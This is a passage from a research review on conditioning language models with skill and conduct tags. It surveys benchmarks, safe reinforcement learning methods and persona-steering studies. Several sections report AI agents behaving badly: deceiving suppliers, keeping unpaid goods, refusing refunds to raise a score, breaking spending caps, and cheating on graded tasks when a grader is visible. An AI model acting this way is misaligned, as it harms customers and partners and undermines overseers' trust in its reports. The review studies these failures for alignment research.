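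These results suggest that a corpus contains plenty of text that is both well written and inoffensive, but they are weaker evidence about experts and fraud. The quality classifier measured how closely a document resembled Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, and it gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic writing and code, which contain much of the expertise. The toxicity classifier was trained on online comments that people had marked as obscene, insulting or threatening. The side letter is polite and fluent, so it would probably score well on both. Nobody appears to have measured how often expert text in a pretraining corpus is dishonest, so the 5% in the invented corpus is a guess.

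### Agents with a goal to reach

An agent rewarded for reaching a goal can use misconduct to reach it. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) tests this with text-based games. The agent reads a scene, chooses from a list of ethical and unethical actions, and is rewarded for reaching one of the game's goals.

According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents that learned the games by reinforcement, without ethical guardrails, were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 and similar models also showed a sharp trade-off between success and ethical behavior. Training data made from records of such agents would contain fewer "successful, good" examples than the invented expert text. But the trade-off describes the agents that existed in 2023, and an agent that was better at finding honest routes to its goals could be both successful and good.

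Newer models still misbehave under pressure to perform. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated work scenarios. Some versions of a scenario ordered the agent to achieve a result, and others only gave it an incentive. Models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most had rates of at least 25%. These rates don't show whether the violations helped the models succeed, which matters because a skill tag selects misconduct only if misconduct goes with success.

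In one experiment, the violations didn't help. *EAIR* (2026) simulated a company whose agents could compensate customers, with a cap of $40 a quarter and a limit of $20 on what an agent could approve by itself. Ten models each played three episodes under mild pressure to meet targets and three under strong pressure. Under strong pressure, average payments rose from $62.83 to $71.96 and violations of the cap increased. The success rate on the service target was 7.3% at both pressure levels, so a success tag applied to these records would not favour the overspending.

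The same experiment shows how a conduct tag can miss misconduct that no single segment contains. Of the 60 episodes, 48 exceeded the cap, and in 47 of those the excess came from several agents' payments, each of which the rules allowed. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would mark all of these payments as good if it labelled them one at a time. It would have to read the whole quarter's accounts to find the violation.

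A lapse under pressure can be a failure of skill rather than a choice to cheat. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) made tasks longer and tools less reliable, and agents then satisfied fewer of their constraints. Their travel plans could still look workable while ignoring the user's explicit requests. An agent might ignore a request because it lost track of it. A conduct classifier would detect only the broken constraint, so its labels would mix incompetence with dishonesty.

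Models have more incentive to misbehave when misconduct directly raises their score. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance, so paying a refund lowers it. Gemini 4 Argon came third on the benchmark. The Russian news report *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) describes the model reasoning that it should ignore a customer's claim for a defective item because a refund would reduce its balance.

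However, higher earnings don't reliably go with worse conduct. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, with an average balance of $9,235, invented price histories. GPT-6 Sol, with $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7, with $10,537, made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Because the comparison included no honest model, it can't show how much the deception earned, and it provides no example for the "successful, good" cell. We don't know whether an honest model could match those balances, so that pair might be infeasible or only unseen.

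Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that in an earlier contest, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements with its competitors, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. It also reports that Opus 5 set a record with an average balance of $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that balance among its results for models running a machine alone, without competitors, so it doesn't show that breaking agreements was profitable. The breaches are also hard to label as good or bad conduct. Breaking a promise is dishonest, but these were promises to fix prices, and customers were better off when a seller broke them.

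### Where skill and misconduct go together

The evidence partly supports a division between prose and goal-directed tasks. In ordinary text, crude measures of quality and offensiveness are nearly independent, and there is probably a lot of text that is both skilled and well-behaved. Agents with targets often break rules, and in some environments the most successful agents break the most. But *EAIR* found no link between overspending and success, so having a goal isn't enough to make skill and misconduct go together; that depends on whether misconduct raises the score.

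Prose can have the same problem. Sales letters, grant applications and company annual reports are written to get a result, and exaggeration may help. A quality label based on how well such documents worked would favor some exaggerated ones, while a label based on clarity or expertise might not. Developers should check the rate of misconduct among the highest-scoring segments of each kind of document, because the average over a whole corpus could be low even if one kind has a high rate.

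*CoffeeBench* (2026) shows how the choice of target can move a request off-distribution. In its simulated coffee market, agents that simply maximised net income committed no observed misconduct, and none traded with or messaged a rival roaster. In a further experiment, the researchers threatened to replace agents unless they reached $20,000 in revenue or, in a separate run, $8,000 in net income. No model had reached either figure in a 30-day run without a target. Honest records of the market therefore include good results, but none at the requested level.

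More capable models don't necessarily cheat more, even on graded tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a reward-hacking benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated least, at 0.8% over 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and several other developers' models had double-digit rates. Yet Opus 5.5 was also among the models that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. Gaming a test and deceiving a business partner are separate kinds of misconduct, so conditioning on a tag for one may not prevent the other.

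A model can also confine its misconduct to one kind of situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the regular model elsewhere, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused. A high skill tag is a kind of grade. If such tags appeared in a model's training data mostly on graded tasks where cheating was rewarded, setting one could bring out the cheating on a request unrelated to any test.

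## Agents told to reach high reward at low cost

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a field where researchers have formally studied joint requests for performance and rule-following. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, called trajectories, without trying anything out for themselves. At each step of a run, the agent earns a reward for progress on a task and may incur a cost for breaking a safety rule. The reward return $R(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$ is the total of its rewards, and the cost return $C(\tau)$ is the running total of its violations. The user sets a cost limit $\kappa$, and the agent's problem is

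$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa.$$

More reward is always better, but the cost only has to stay within the limit. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it.

Most of the tasks involve simulated robots and cars. In one, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses them or exceeds a speed limit. In another, a robot earns reward for running around a circle, but the safe region is smaller than the circle.

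### Two target numbers

The Decision Transformer imitates past runs given a requested return. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave it a second target, for cost. A user who sets the targets to 80 and 10 is asking for 80 units of reward with at most 10 units of cost. As in the original, the program subtracts each step's reward and cost, so the targets show what remains:

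$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

This is joint conditioning with numbers in place of tags. It is useful because users can change the cost limit without retraining the agent, which most earlier methods didn't allow.

### Six runs of a delivery robot

Suppose a robot earns one unit of reward for each parcel it delivers and incurs one unit of cost for each red light it runs. Its dataset holds six invented runs:

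| Run | Parcels delivered | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 2 |
| D | 45 | 3 |
| E | 70 | 5 |
| F | 90 | 8 |

The dataset's Pareto frontier, PF, gives the highest reward return among runs that stay within a cost limit. The inverse frontier, IPF, gives the highest reward return among runs at or above it:

$$\text{PF}(\kappa) = \max_{C(\tau) \le \kappa} R(\tau), \qquad \text{IPF}(\kappa) = \max_{C(\tau) \ge \kappa} R(\tau).$$

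With a limit of 3, PF is 50, from run C, and IPF is 90, from run F. Liu and colleagues call a dataset $\epsilon$-reducible when $\text{PF}(\kappa) = \text{IPF}(\kappa) + \epsilon$, so here $\epsilon$ is −40. A negative value means that the most rewarded run breaks the limit, so an agent that only pursues reward will probably break it too. If $\epsilon$ is positive, the most rewarded run is also safe, and the problem reduces to seeking reward.

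Liu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller $\epsilon$ makes a task harder, and they tested this on two robot tasks. They made $\epsilon$ positive by deleting the runs that exceeded the limit and earned more reward than runs at the limit, which is like removing E and F from the table. A Decision Transformer trained with no cost target averaged 3.58 times the cost limit with the full data and 0.97 times with the reduced data, while its reward stayed the same. Two other standard methods trained on the reduced data also averaged within the limit, but they lost some reward.

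The measure is fragile because it depends on two extreme runs. If the data also included a run in which the robot delivered 95 parcels without a violation because the streets happened to be empty, $\epsilon$ would rise from −40 to +5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that lucky runs can distort the measure. A developer applying it to text would do better to compare the top few percent of segments than the single best ones.

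### Asking for a pair that no run achieved

Suppose the user asks the robot for 90 parcels and at most 3 red lights. Liu and colleagues call such a pair infeasible, although the data alone show only that no recorded run matches it. The agent could imitate run F, which delivers the parcels, or run C, which stays within the limit, and nothing in the training objective favours C.

They address this by adding relabeled runs to the training data. The procedure picks a cost target at random, then a reward target higher than any run with that cost achieved. It finds the most rewarding run within the cost target and adds a copy labeled with the impossible request. For a request $(\rho, \kappa)$ and best safe run $\tau^*$, it raises every reward label in the copy by $\rho - R(\tau^*)$ and every cost label by $\kappa - C(\tau^*)$. In the example, a copy of run C gets 40 added to its reward labels and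 1 to its cost labels, so it begins with the targets 90 and 3. The agent learns to respond to "90 parcels, 3 red lights" by driving as in run C. Cost takes priority over reward because the researchers chose to copy a run that stays within the cost target.

They also made the agent choose its actions partly at random, with a small bonus for variety. An agent that always picks a single action can make the same error at every step, and the errors add up.

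The table shows averages over five robot tasks. A reward of 100 matches the best run in the dataset, and a cost of 1 is exactly the limit.

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with a cost target added | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| The same without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| The same without random actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

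According to the paper, adding a cost target alone "can hardly ensure safety in practice". In the task with a running car, the agent in the top row slightly outperformed the best run in its data, but its cost was almost 12 times the limit.

The full method stayed within the limit on all five tasks and lost little reward. It needed both changes. Without relabelling, it exceeded the limit on every task, and without random actions, it exceeded the limit on four and barely met it on the fifth. Language models usually choose their words partly at random already, so only relabelling would be new for text.

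Liu and colleagues also held the cost target fixed and kept raising the reward target. Without relabelling, the agent's cost rose until it passed the limit, whereas with relabelling, reward levelled off and the agent stayed safe. Asking for more skill can therefore worsen conduct even at the same conduct setting, unless training has covered that conflict.

### Requested and achieved cost

Even with these changes, agents don't reliably match their cost targets. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) plotted the costs that trained Constrained Decision Transformers incurred against the target costs. Some agents exceeded their targets, some stayed far below them, and others did both at different targets.

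The agents exceeded the limit of 20 on two of nine tasks, reaching 2.23 times the limit on one of them. On a task with a hopping robot, the agent used only 12% of the limit and earned a reward of 68, although other targets would have earned 83 without exceeding it.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between requested and achieved returns is a small bias plus a smooth random function. The function shrinks in proportion to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. Because it is smooth, testing one target gives information about nearby targets. Their method starts from targets known to be safe and tries new ones only when a statistical model predicts with high confidence that the cost will stay within the limit.

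This adjustment brought the agents within the limit on all nine tasks without retraining them. On the worst task, the cost fell from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward fell only from 47 to 41. The targets worked better as settings to calibrate than as literal instructions. Cui and colleagues' quality labels worked similarly, since "medium-high" often gave better code than "high".

### A limit treated as a value to match

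*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), gives one explanation for the mismatch. The Constrained Decision Transformer treats reward and cost as the same kind of input, which Su and colleagues call a "symmetry fallacy" because reward is a flexible goal and cost is a rigid limit.

Run D is the only run in the delivery data with a cost of exactly 3. Run C delivered more parcels with fewer violations, but its cost label is 2. An agent trained on the original labels therefore learns to run three red lights when given a cost of 3, although the user meant "no more than three". Liu and colleagues partly fix this by adding copies of run C with a cost label of 3.

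Su and colleagues make the repair general. They delete every run that exceeds the limit, then raise the cost labels of each remaining run so that it starts at the limit:

$$C'_t = C_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big).$$

Runs E and F disappear, and A, B, C and D all start with the label 3. The label now covers everything the user would accept, and the reward target selects among the safe runs. In a simple driving task with a penalty for speeds above 10, an agent trained only on runs at exactly 10 kept overshooting and correcting, while an agent trained on all the safe runs drove smoothly and kept a margin below 10.

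This method stayed within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. On the SafetyGym tasks, it averaged a reward of 42 and a cost of 0.73, compared with 54 and 1.06 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. Agents that only imitated the safe runs averaged 34 and 0.75. Filtering alone therefore achieved about the same average cost, and the rest of the method mainly added reward. A drawback is that the developer has to set the limit before training.

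In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the training objective. Maximum-likelihood training, which includes next-token prediction, teaches a model to produce whatever the data contain under a given label. The model therefore learns to match the requested cost, whereas the user wants as much reward as possible while staying below that cost.

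Bai and colleagues also extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' proof to two targets. Up to a constant factor, their bound on the gap is the same, except that $\alpha$ is replaced by joint coverage, $\alpha_F$, the fraction of past runs that achieved both the requested reward and the requested cost. In the earlier example of 10-step runs, a reward target that a tenth of past runs achieved gave a bound of 1.2. If only a tenth of those runs also had the requested cost, joint coverage is one in a hundred. Ignoring the constant, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10.

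The paper describes this as a bound on the mismatch for both targets, but the cost inequality only limits how far the achieved cost can fall below the target. Safety depends on how far the cost can rise above the target, which the same proof would probably bound too.

### Adding a penalty for cost

Bai and colleagues' own agent, the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer, keeps both targets but no longer relies on imitation alone. Training gives more weight to runs with high reward and low cost, and steers the agent towards actions with high estimated future reward. It also penalises the agent's estimated future cost. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, changes during training:

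$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta(\hat{J}_c - \kappa)\big).$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the agent's estimated cost, $\kappa$ is a reference level for training, and $\beta$ sets how fast the penalty adjusts. The penalty grows when the estimated cost is above $\kappa$. It only pushes the cost down, unlike a target that the agent tries to match from either side.

When results were averaged over three cost limits, the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the limit on 11 of 34 tasks and the new agent on 5. On the driving tasks, average reward rose from 40 to 69 while cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71. It is less clear that the penalty was responsible for these improvements, because Bai and colleagues tested the components separately on only three tasks, and the Constrained Decision Transformer already stayed within the limit on all three. Leaving out the penalty raised the cost on those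 tasks but didn't push it over the limit.

Scarce data did less harm than the bound might suggest. When the researchers removed the highest-reward 40% of runs from five datasets, the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the limit on one task, and the new agent never exceeded it.

### Several limits at once

A developer might want separate conduct tags for honesty, privacy and harm. Ni, You and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent problem in *CORMA*, using robots with up to three limits: on collisions or crossing boundaries, on going too fast, and on going too slowly. A Constrained Decision Transformer with a separate cost target for each limit broke at least one limit on nine of ten tasks.

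CORMA removes the need for the user to set a reward target. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* also criticises hand-set reward targets for limiting flexibility. In CORMA, a separate predictor for each cost limit estimates how much reward the agent can still earn within that limit. Each predictor learns from runs with relatively high reward and a low cost of the type it covers. Another network, the router, weights the predictions and combines them into one target, which goes to the part of the model that chooses actions.

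If predictor $i$ gives a mean $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$ and the router gives it the weight $w_i$, the combined mean is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i w_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

The target is an average, so it can exceed what the strictest limit allows. If the speed limit permits a reward of 80 and the collision limit permits 40, equal weights and variances give a target of 60. The target drops to 40 only if the router puts nearly all the weight on the collision limit, and even 40 may be too high when both limits apply.

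CORMA met every limit on all ten tasks. It failed on six without the predictors and router, and on all ten with a single predictor for all the limits. Ni and colleagues also tested a circling drone under combinations of limits unlike those in the training data. CORMA stayed within all three limits, while the other methods broke them by larger margins as the combinations became less like those in training.

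A developer could try something similar with text by setting only the conduct tags and letting the model predict a skill tag before it writes. The predicted skill level would then be one that appears alongside good conduct in the training data. Ordinary training would make the model predict a typical level rather than the best one, so the developer would have to train the skill prediction on the more skilled examples, as CORMA does.

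### What this implies for tags on text

A conduct tag makes a model more likely to write text that resembles training passages with the same tag. It doesn't check the output or rank conduct above skill. If the finance director asks for the side letter, a model with both tags set might write either a skilled deception or an honest refusal.

Simple tags avoid part of the robots' problem. Korbak and colleagues put the same "good" marker on every segment that reached the threshold, so the marker covers the whole acceptable range, much as Su and colleagues' revised labels do. Numerical scores, such as those in Rewards-in-Context, are more prone to the problem, because asking for a moderate harmlessness score means asking for moderately harmless text rather than text that is at least that harmless.

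To make conduct take priority, a developer could copy Liu and colleagues' relabelling. The training data would include the director's request with both tags set, followed by the best honest reply, perhaps one that explains how to account for the right of return openly. This would teach the model which tag to give up when it can't satisfy both, but it would also make the skill tag less reliable, because the tag would sometimes precede text that doesn't do what the user asked. Impossible requests would also be harder to find than they are for robots. Many recorded robot runs share the same task, so a program can compute the frontier from them. A text corpus rarely contains many answers to the same request, so someone would have to judge which requests have no honest solution.

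A constraint in the usual sense must act on what the model does. SafeBeam comes closer to this than a tag does, because it discards candidates while the model is writing. The Constrained Decision Transformer also needs the cost of each step as it runs. A text model would have to get these costs from a classifier, which would miss some misconduct.

The robot experiments are in some ways an easier test than text would be. The simulator counts every violation exactly, so even a skilled agent cannot hide one, yet conditioning still fails. Liu and colleagues also thinned out repetitive runs so that their data covered the range of rewards and costs more evenly, but an ordinary text corpus has not been balanced this way. Their default limit allowed a cost of 10 per run, whereas a developer would want no fraud at all, and Liu and colleagues say that zero violations is still difficult to achieve.

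In other ways the comparison is too harsh. Researchers chose these tasks because reward and safety conflict, as with the circle that is larger than the safe region. Skill and honesty in accounting conflict much less often, so a model can usually provide both. The tasks are also small, and each agent learns only from runs recorded for its own task. A language model trained on no text by honest experts in one subject has probably been trained on text by honest experts in many others.

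## Whether models can combine attributes rarely or never seen together

If all the skilled writing about locks in a corpus is by burglars, a model might still learn to write as an honest locksmith from text by doctors and engineers who are both skilled and honest. Researchers call this ability to combine learned attributes in new ways compositional generalisation. Joint conditioning relies on it wherever the training data contain little or no text that is both skilled and well-behaved. Researchers have tested it on simpler attributes, such as the sentiment and topic of a review, and on personas with unusual mixtures of traits.

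### Leaving combinations out of the training data

*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called CompMCTG, built from four collections of reviews. Each review has labels for two to four attributes. One collection of restaurant reviews has labels for sentiment (positive or negative), the reviewer's gender (male or female), tense (past or present) and five types of food, which makes 40 combinations. The other collections have 8 or 12.

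The researchers trained models on some of the combinations, then requested both those and the missing ones. Classifiers checked each attribute in the output. There were three ways of choosing the training combinations:

- All but one, averaged over every choice of the missing combination.
- Half, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training differ as much as possible from the pairs in the test.
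- As few as possible while still including every attribute value. For the restaurant reviews, this means 5 of the 40.

One model, GPT-2 Medium, was fine-tuned on text preceded by a control code for each attribute, as in CTRL. This is conditional training with several tags at once. Another, LLaMA-2 7B, was not trained on the codes but received five example reviews in its prompt. The table gives the average accuracy over all attributes and collections.

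| Combinations available | Control codes, seen | Control codes, unseen | LLaMA-2, seen | LLaMA-2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but one | 78.9% | 75.1% | 62.6% | 40.8% |
| Half | 77.8% | 70.0% | 63.0% | 42.1% |
| As few as possible | 77.9% | 65.9% | 62.8% | 43.0% |

The control-code model's accuracy fell by about 4, 8 and 12 points on unseen combinations but hardly changed on seen ones. The model was therefore only slightly less accurate on an unseen combination when it had trained on nearly all the others.

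These averages understate the loss for a user who needs every attribute to be right. In a collection labelled only for sentiment and topic, leaving out one combination lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 66.5% on sentiment and from 88.7% to 77.2% on topic. If the two kinds of error were independent, the share of reviews with both attributes right would fall from 64% to 51%.

LLaMA-2 lost around 20 points however many combinations were available, but the comparison is unfair. The prompts used codes such as "cuisine-0" instead of words, so the model had to infer each code's meaning from the examples. All five examples matched the request for seen combinations, but for unseen ones they came from a random selection of other combinations. The product reviews have two sentiments and six topics, so with one combination missing, only one of the other 11 has the requested topic. Five examples from different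 combinations would miss that topic more than half the time, leaving its code unexplained. Much of the drop probably comes from these missing definitions rather than from trouble combining attributes. GPT-3.5 lost only about 7 points with the same kind of prompt.

### Why fewer combinations make a larger gap

The control-code model didn't lose all its attributes equally. These are its results on the restaurant reviews after training on the fewest combinations:

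| Attribute | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 84.1% | 82.4% | 50% |
| Type of food | 54.7% | 55.8% | 20% |
| Tense | 69.1% | 52.7% | 50% |
| Gender | 70.0% | 48.4% | 50% |

Sentiment and food survived, while tense and gender fell to about chance. When a model is asked for a combination it hasn't seen, its output can therefore lose one attribute completely and keep another almost intact. Skill seems likely to leave clearer traces in a text than honesty does. If so, the output for a joint request could keep the skill but lose the honesty.

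A model asked for two attributes might lose one if its training corpus contains only skilled, dishonest text and unskilled, honest text. The two tags always change together, so any difference between the two kinds of text could belong to either tag. When a user asks for skilled, honest text, the data don't show what each tag should contribute. Adding unskilled, dishonest text helps a great deal, because the model can then compare honest and dishonest text at the same level of skill. With three of the four combinations in the corpus, it has a basis for guessing the fourth.

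The choice of training combinations matters as well as their number. When Zhong and colleagues picked half of the restaurant combinations at random for training, the control-code model's gap was close to zero. The gap was nearly 6% of the model's accuracy when they chose the half to differ as much as possible from the test combinations.

Their explanation is that models overfit to the combinations they have seen and treat a new one like the most similar one they have seen. A model trained on positive sports text in the past tense may still write in the past tense when a user asks for the present. Nothing in the output signals the mistake. In the hardest test, the control-code model's text was equally predictable to a reference model for seen and unseen combinations, so the text was probably just as fluent when it had the wrong attributes.

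Methods that learned each attribute separately did much worse. One maps the texts for each attribute to a region of an internal space, then generates from where the requested regions overlap. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 55.6% when a single combination was missing from the training data. When the researchers plotted the regions for one collection, they found overlaps only for combinations that appeared in training. This is a reason to put skill and conduct tags on the same corpus instead of training each tag on its own data.

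The researchers also tried to make models practise recombining attributes. Each training step takes a batch of text $B$ and works out the update it would cause. It then tests the updated model on a second batch, $B'$, which has the same attributes in different combinations. If $L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters and $\alpha$ the size of the update, training minimises

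$$L(\theta; B) + \lambda\,L\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; B);\ B'\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second test. The added term penalises updates that suit the first batch but make predictions worse for the second. This improved accuracy on unseen combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but never by more than 3.64 points.

The method also needs combinations to train on. If no text were both skilled and well-behaved, the method could only recombine a batch of skilled misconduct and unskilled good conduct into unskilled misconduct, not the skilled good conduct the user wants.

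None of these attributes concerns skill or ethics, and the models are old (GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023). The mildest test, which leaves out one combination of many, is probably the closest to real pretraining, because a real corpus contains skilled, honest text about many subjects and lacks it only for some. However, skill and conduct can be harder to separate than tense and sentiment. A review can be positive in any tense, but a sales letter may succeed partly because of the exaggeration that an honesty tag is supposed to remove.

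### Personas that go against the stereotype

Some attributes are compatible but seldom occur together. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. Their example is a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They took 60 stances from Pew Research Center surveys, paired each with demographic groups, and prompted seven models to write statements from each persona's point of view. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stance in the prompt.

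| Subject | Stance alone | Stance typical of the group | Stance unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models were 9.7 points less likely to write the requested stance when it was unusual for the group named in the prompt. They could express these stances well enough when the prompt named no group, so the difficulty came from the combination. Models often wrote the group's stereotypical stance when the prompt asked for the opposite.

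A pair of tags could conflict in the same way. If most of the successful salespeople in the training data misled their customers, a high skill tag makes misleading text more likely, while an honesty tag makes it less likely. A model trained on many examples with both tags can learn what text follows the pair. With few examples, it has to rely more on what each tag usually predicts, and it may write a skilled salesperson who misleads customers despite the honesty tag.

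The combinations in this study aren't very unusual among real people. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Greater capability helped, but not reliably. GPT-3.5 had no such gap on gender, but its score on politics still fell from 100% to 83.5%. For the DPO-tuned Tulu 2 models, the gap on politics was 24 points at 7 billion parameters and 9 points at 70 billion. For Llama 2 Chat, it was about 15 points at both sizes. GPT-3.5 also wrote the least varied statements of the seven models. A model can therefore satisfy an unusual request by repeating a narrow version of it, which an accuracy score wouldn't detect.

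More recent work tries to train models to preserve these combinations. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuirkyMind, a method that represents each person as both a written backstory and a summary vector that becomes extra input to the model. It then simulates a conversation made of survey questions. At each turn, one training objective moves the model's representation of the person towards the answer that person gave and away from the other options. A second objective trains the model to express the answer in words.

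The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with personas split by whether their answers match the most common ones in their group.

| Model | Method | Typical personas | Atypical personas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt only | 29.3% | 27.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | QuirkyMind | 39.8% | 36.5% | 3.3 |
| Mistral 3 8B | Prompt only | 28.5% | 26.8% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 3 8B | QuirkyMind | 40.6% | 38.2% | 2.4 |

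QuirkyMind improved accuracy by 9 to 12 points for both typical and unusual personas, but the models remained less accurate on unusual ones, and the gap widened slightly. Some of the gain may come from the conversation, because a person's earlier answers are evidence about the next one. Even with QuirkyMind, the models were wrong more than half the time.

Chu and colleagues also sorted about 400 errors by type. In about an eighth, the model gave a single consistent outlook to a person whose views don't usually go together. The researchers suspect that their training contributed, because its consistency objectives may penalise contradictions too heavily. Training for consistency could therefore remove unusual combinations that real people have.

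### Adding two traits to a model's internal state

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) surveyed a larger set of pairs in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They studied 19 general traits, such as humorous, sarcastic, optimistic and conscientious, in the model Qwen3-8B. They used persona vectors instead of tags. Each vector is the model's average internal state over responses that show a trait, minus the average over responses that don't. Adding the vector while the model writes usually strengthens the trait.

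The 19 traits make 171 pairs. For each pair, the researchers added both vectors at full strength, and another model scored each trait from 0 to 100. They sorted the results into three groups:

- Constructive: both traits score at least 50, and neither falls more than 20 points below its best score alone.
- Dominant: one trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 points.
- Destructive: both traits fall by more than 20 points.

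"Constructive" means only that both traits survive, although the name suggests that they reinforce each other. The outcome depended heavily on whether the model already showed a trait strongly without steering, as it did for three of the 19 traits.

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shown by default | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One shown by default | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
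| Neither shown by default | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model doesn't normally show. When the model already showed one of the two traits, the worst outcome was losing one of them.

Some of the failures may have little to do with combining traits. Some pairs may be infeasible, since the list includes both apathetic and charismatic, and no speaker could easily be both. Adding two vectors also disturbs the model more than adding one. If the vectors have equal length and lie at right angles, their sum is about 1.4 times as long as either one. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of that length, so they can't rule out that adding any vector that long damages the output, whatever its direction.

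The definitions of dominant and destructive pairs also overlap. A pair would meet both if one trait fell from 90 to 60 and the other from 90 to 40. The counts for these groups therefore depend partly on which label takes priority.

The paper also scored Qwen3-8B on nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including being resourceful, goal-oriented and ethical. Without any steering, the model showed all nine strongly in its answers to short task descriptions. This supports the idea that competence and ethical conduct are compatible in one model. But the model's developers produced this default behaviour through post-training, so the result doesn't show that a pair of tags could produce it.

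### Training a model to follow tags against the context

Castillo and colleagues change pretraining so that tags keep their influence even when the surrounding text conflicts with them. Their models are Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M. Their tags are features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity.

The researchers started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B. They kept 16,261 that had a clear meaning and were neither too rare nor too common, then merged similar ones into groups. For Mancelle-3B, they selected 844 groups that together describe the corpus well, and each group serves as one tag.

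Each tag marks a property as present in a segment (positive) or absent from it (negative). The number of tags varies at random, up to 48 of each kind, so that the model doesn't depend on a fixed number. Negative tags would suit conduct well, because developers often want to rule out behavior such as deceit.

The tags have a separate channel, a second network called the encoder. The part of the model that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. In ordinary use, the model also predicts tags for its own next segment, and the user steers it by shifting this prediction towards the desired tags. The researchers acknowledge that hostile text might influence these predictions, although they think an attacker would need access to the model's internals.

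A separate channel is useful only if the model learns to rely on it. Call the text so far $C$, the next segment $Y$ and the tags $F$. The lowest loss a model can reach is the entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ without tags and $H(Y \mid C, F)$ with them. The difference,

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C),$$

is the information that the tags add to the context, which is small when the earlier text already gives away what comes next.

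Splicing increases the model's reliance on the tags. The researchers cut the text at 15% of the boundaries between segments, about 63 million out of 420 million, and shuffle the continuations among the cuts. A page about volcanoes might then continue with a passage about tax. The positive tags describe the tax passage, and the negative tags name properties that the original continuation had and the tax passage lacks. The preceding text would lead the model to expect more about volcanoes, so it can predict the tax passage well only by following the tags.

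For a conduct tag, splicing would sometimes put an honest passage after a dishonest one, which would train the model to become honest when the tag requires it, whatever came before. But splicing only rearranges segments, so if no segment in the original corpus is both skilled and honest about locks, none in the spliced corpus will be either.

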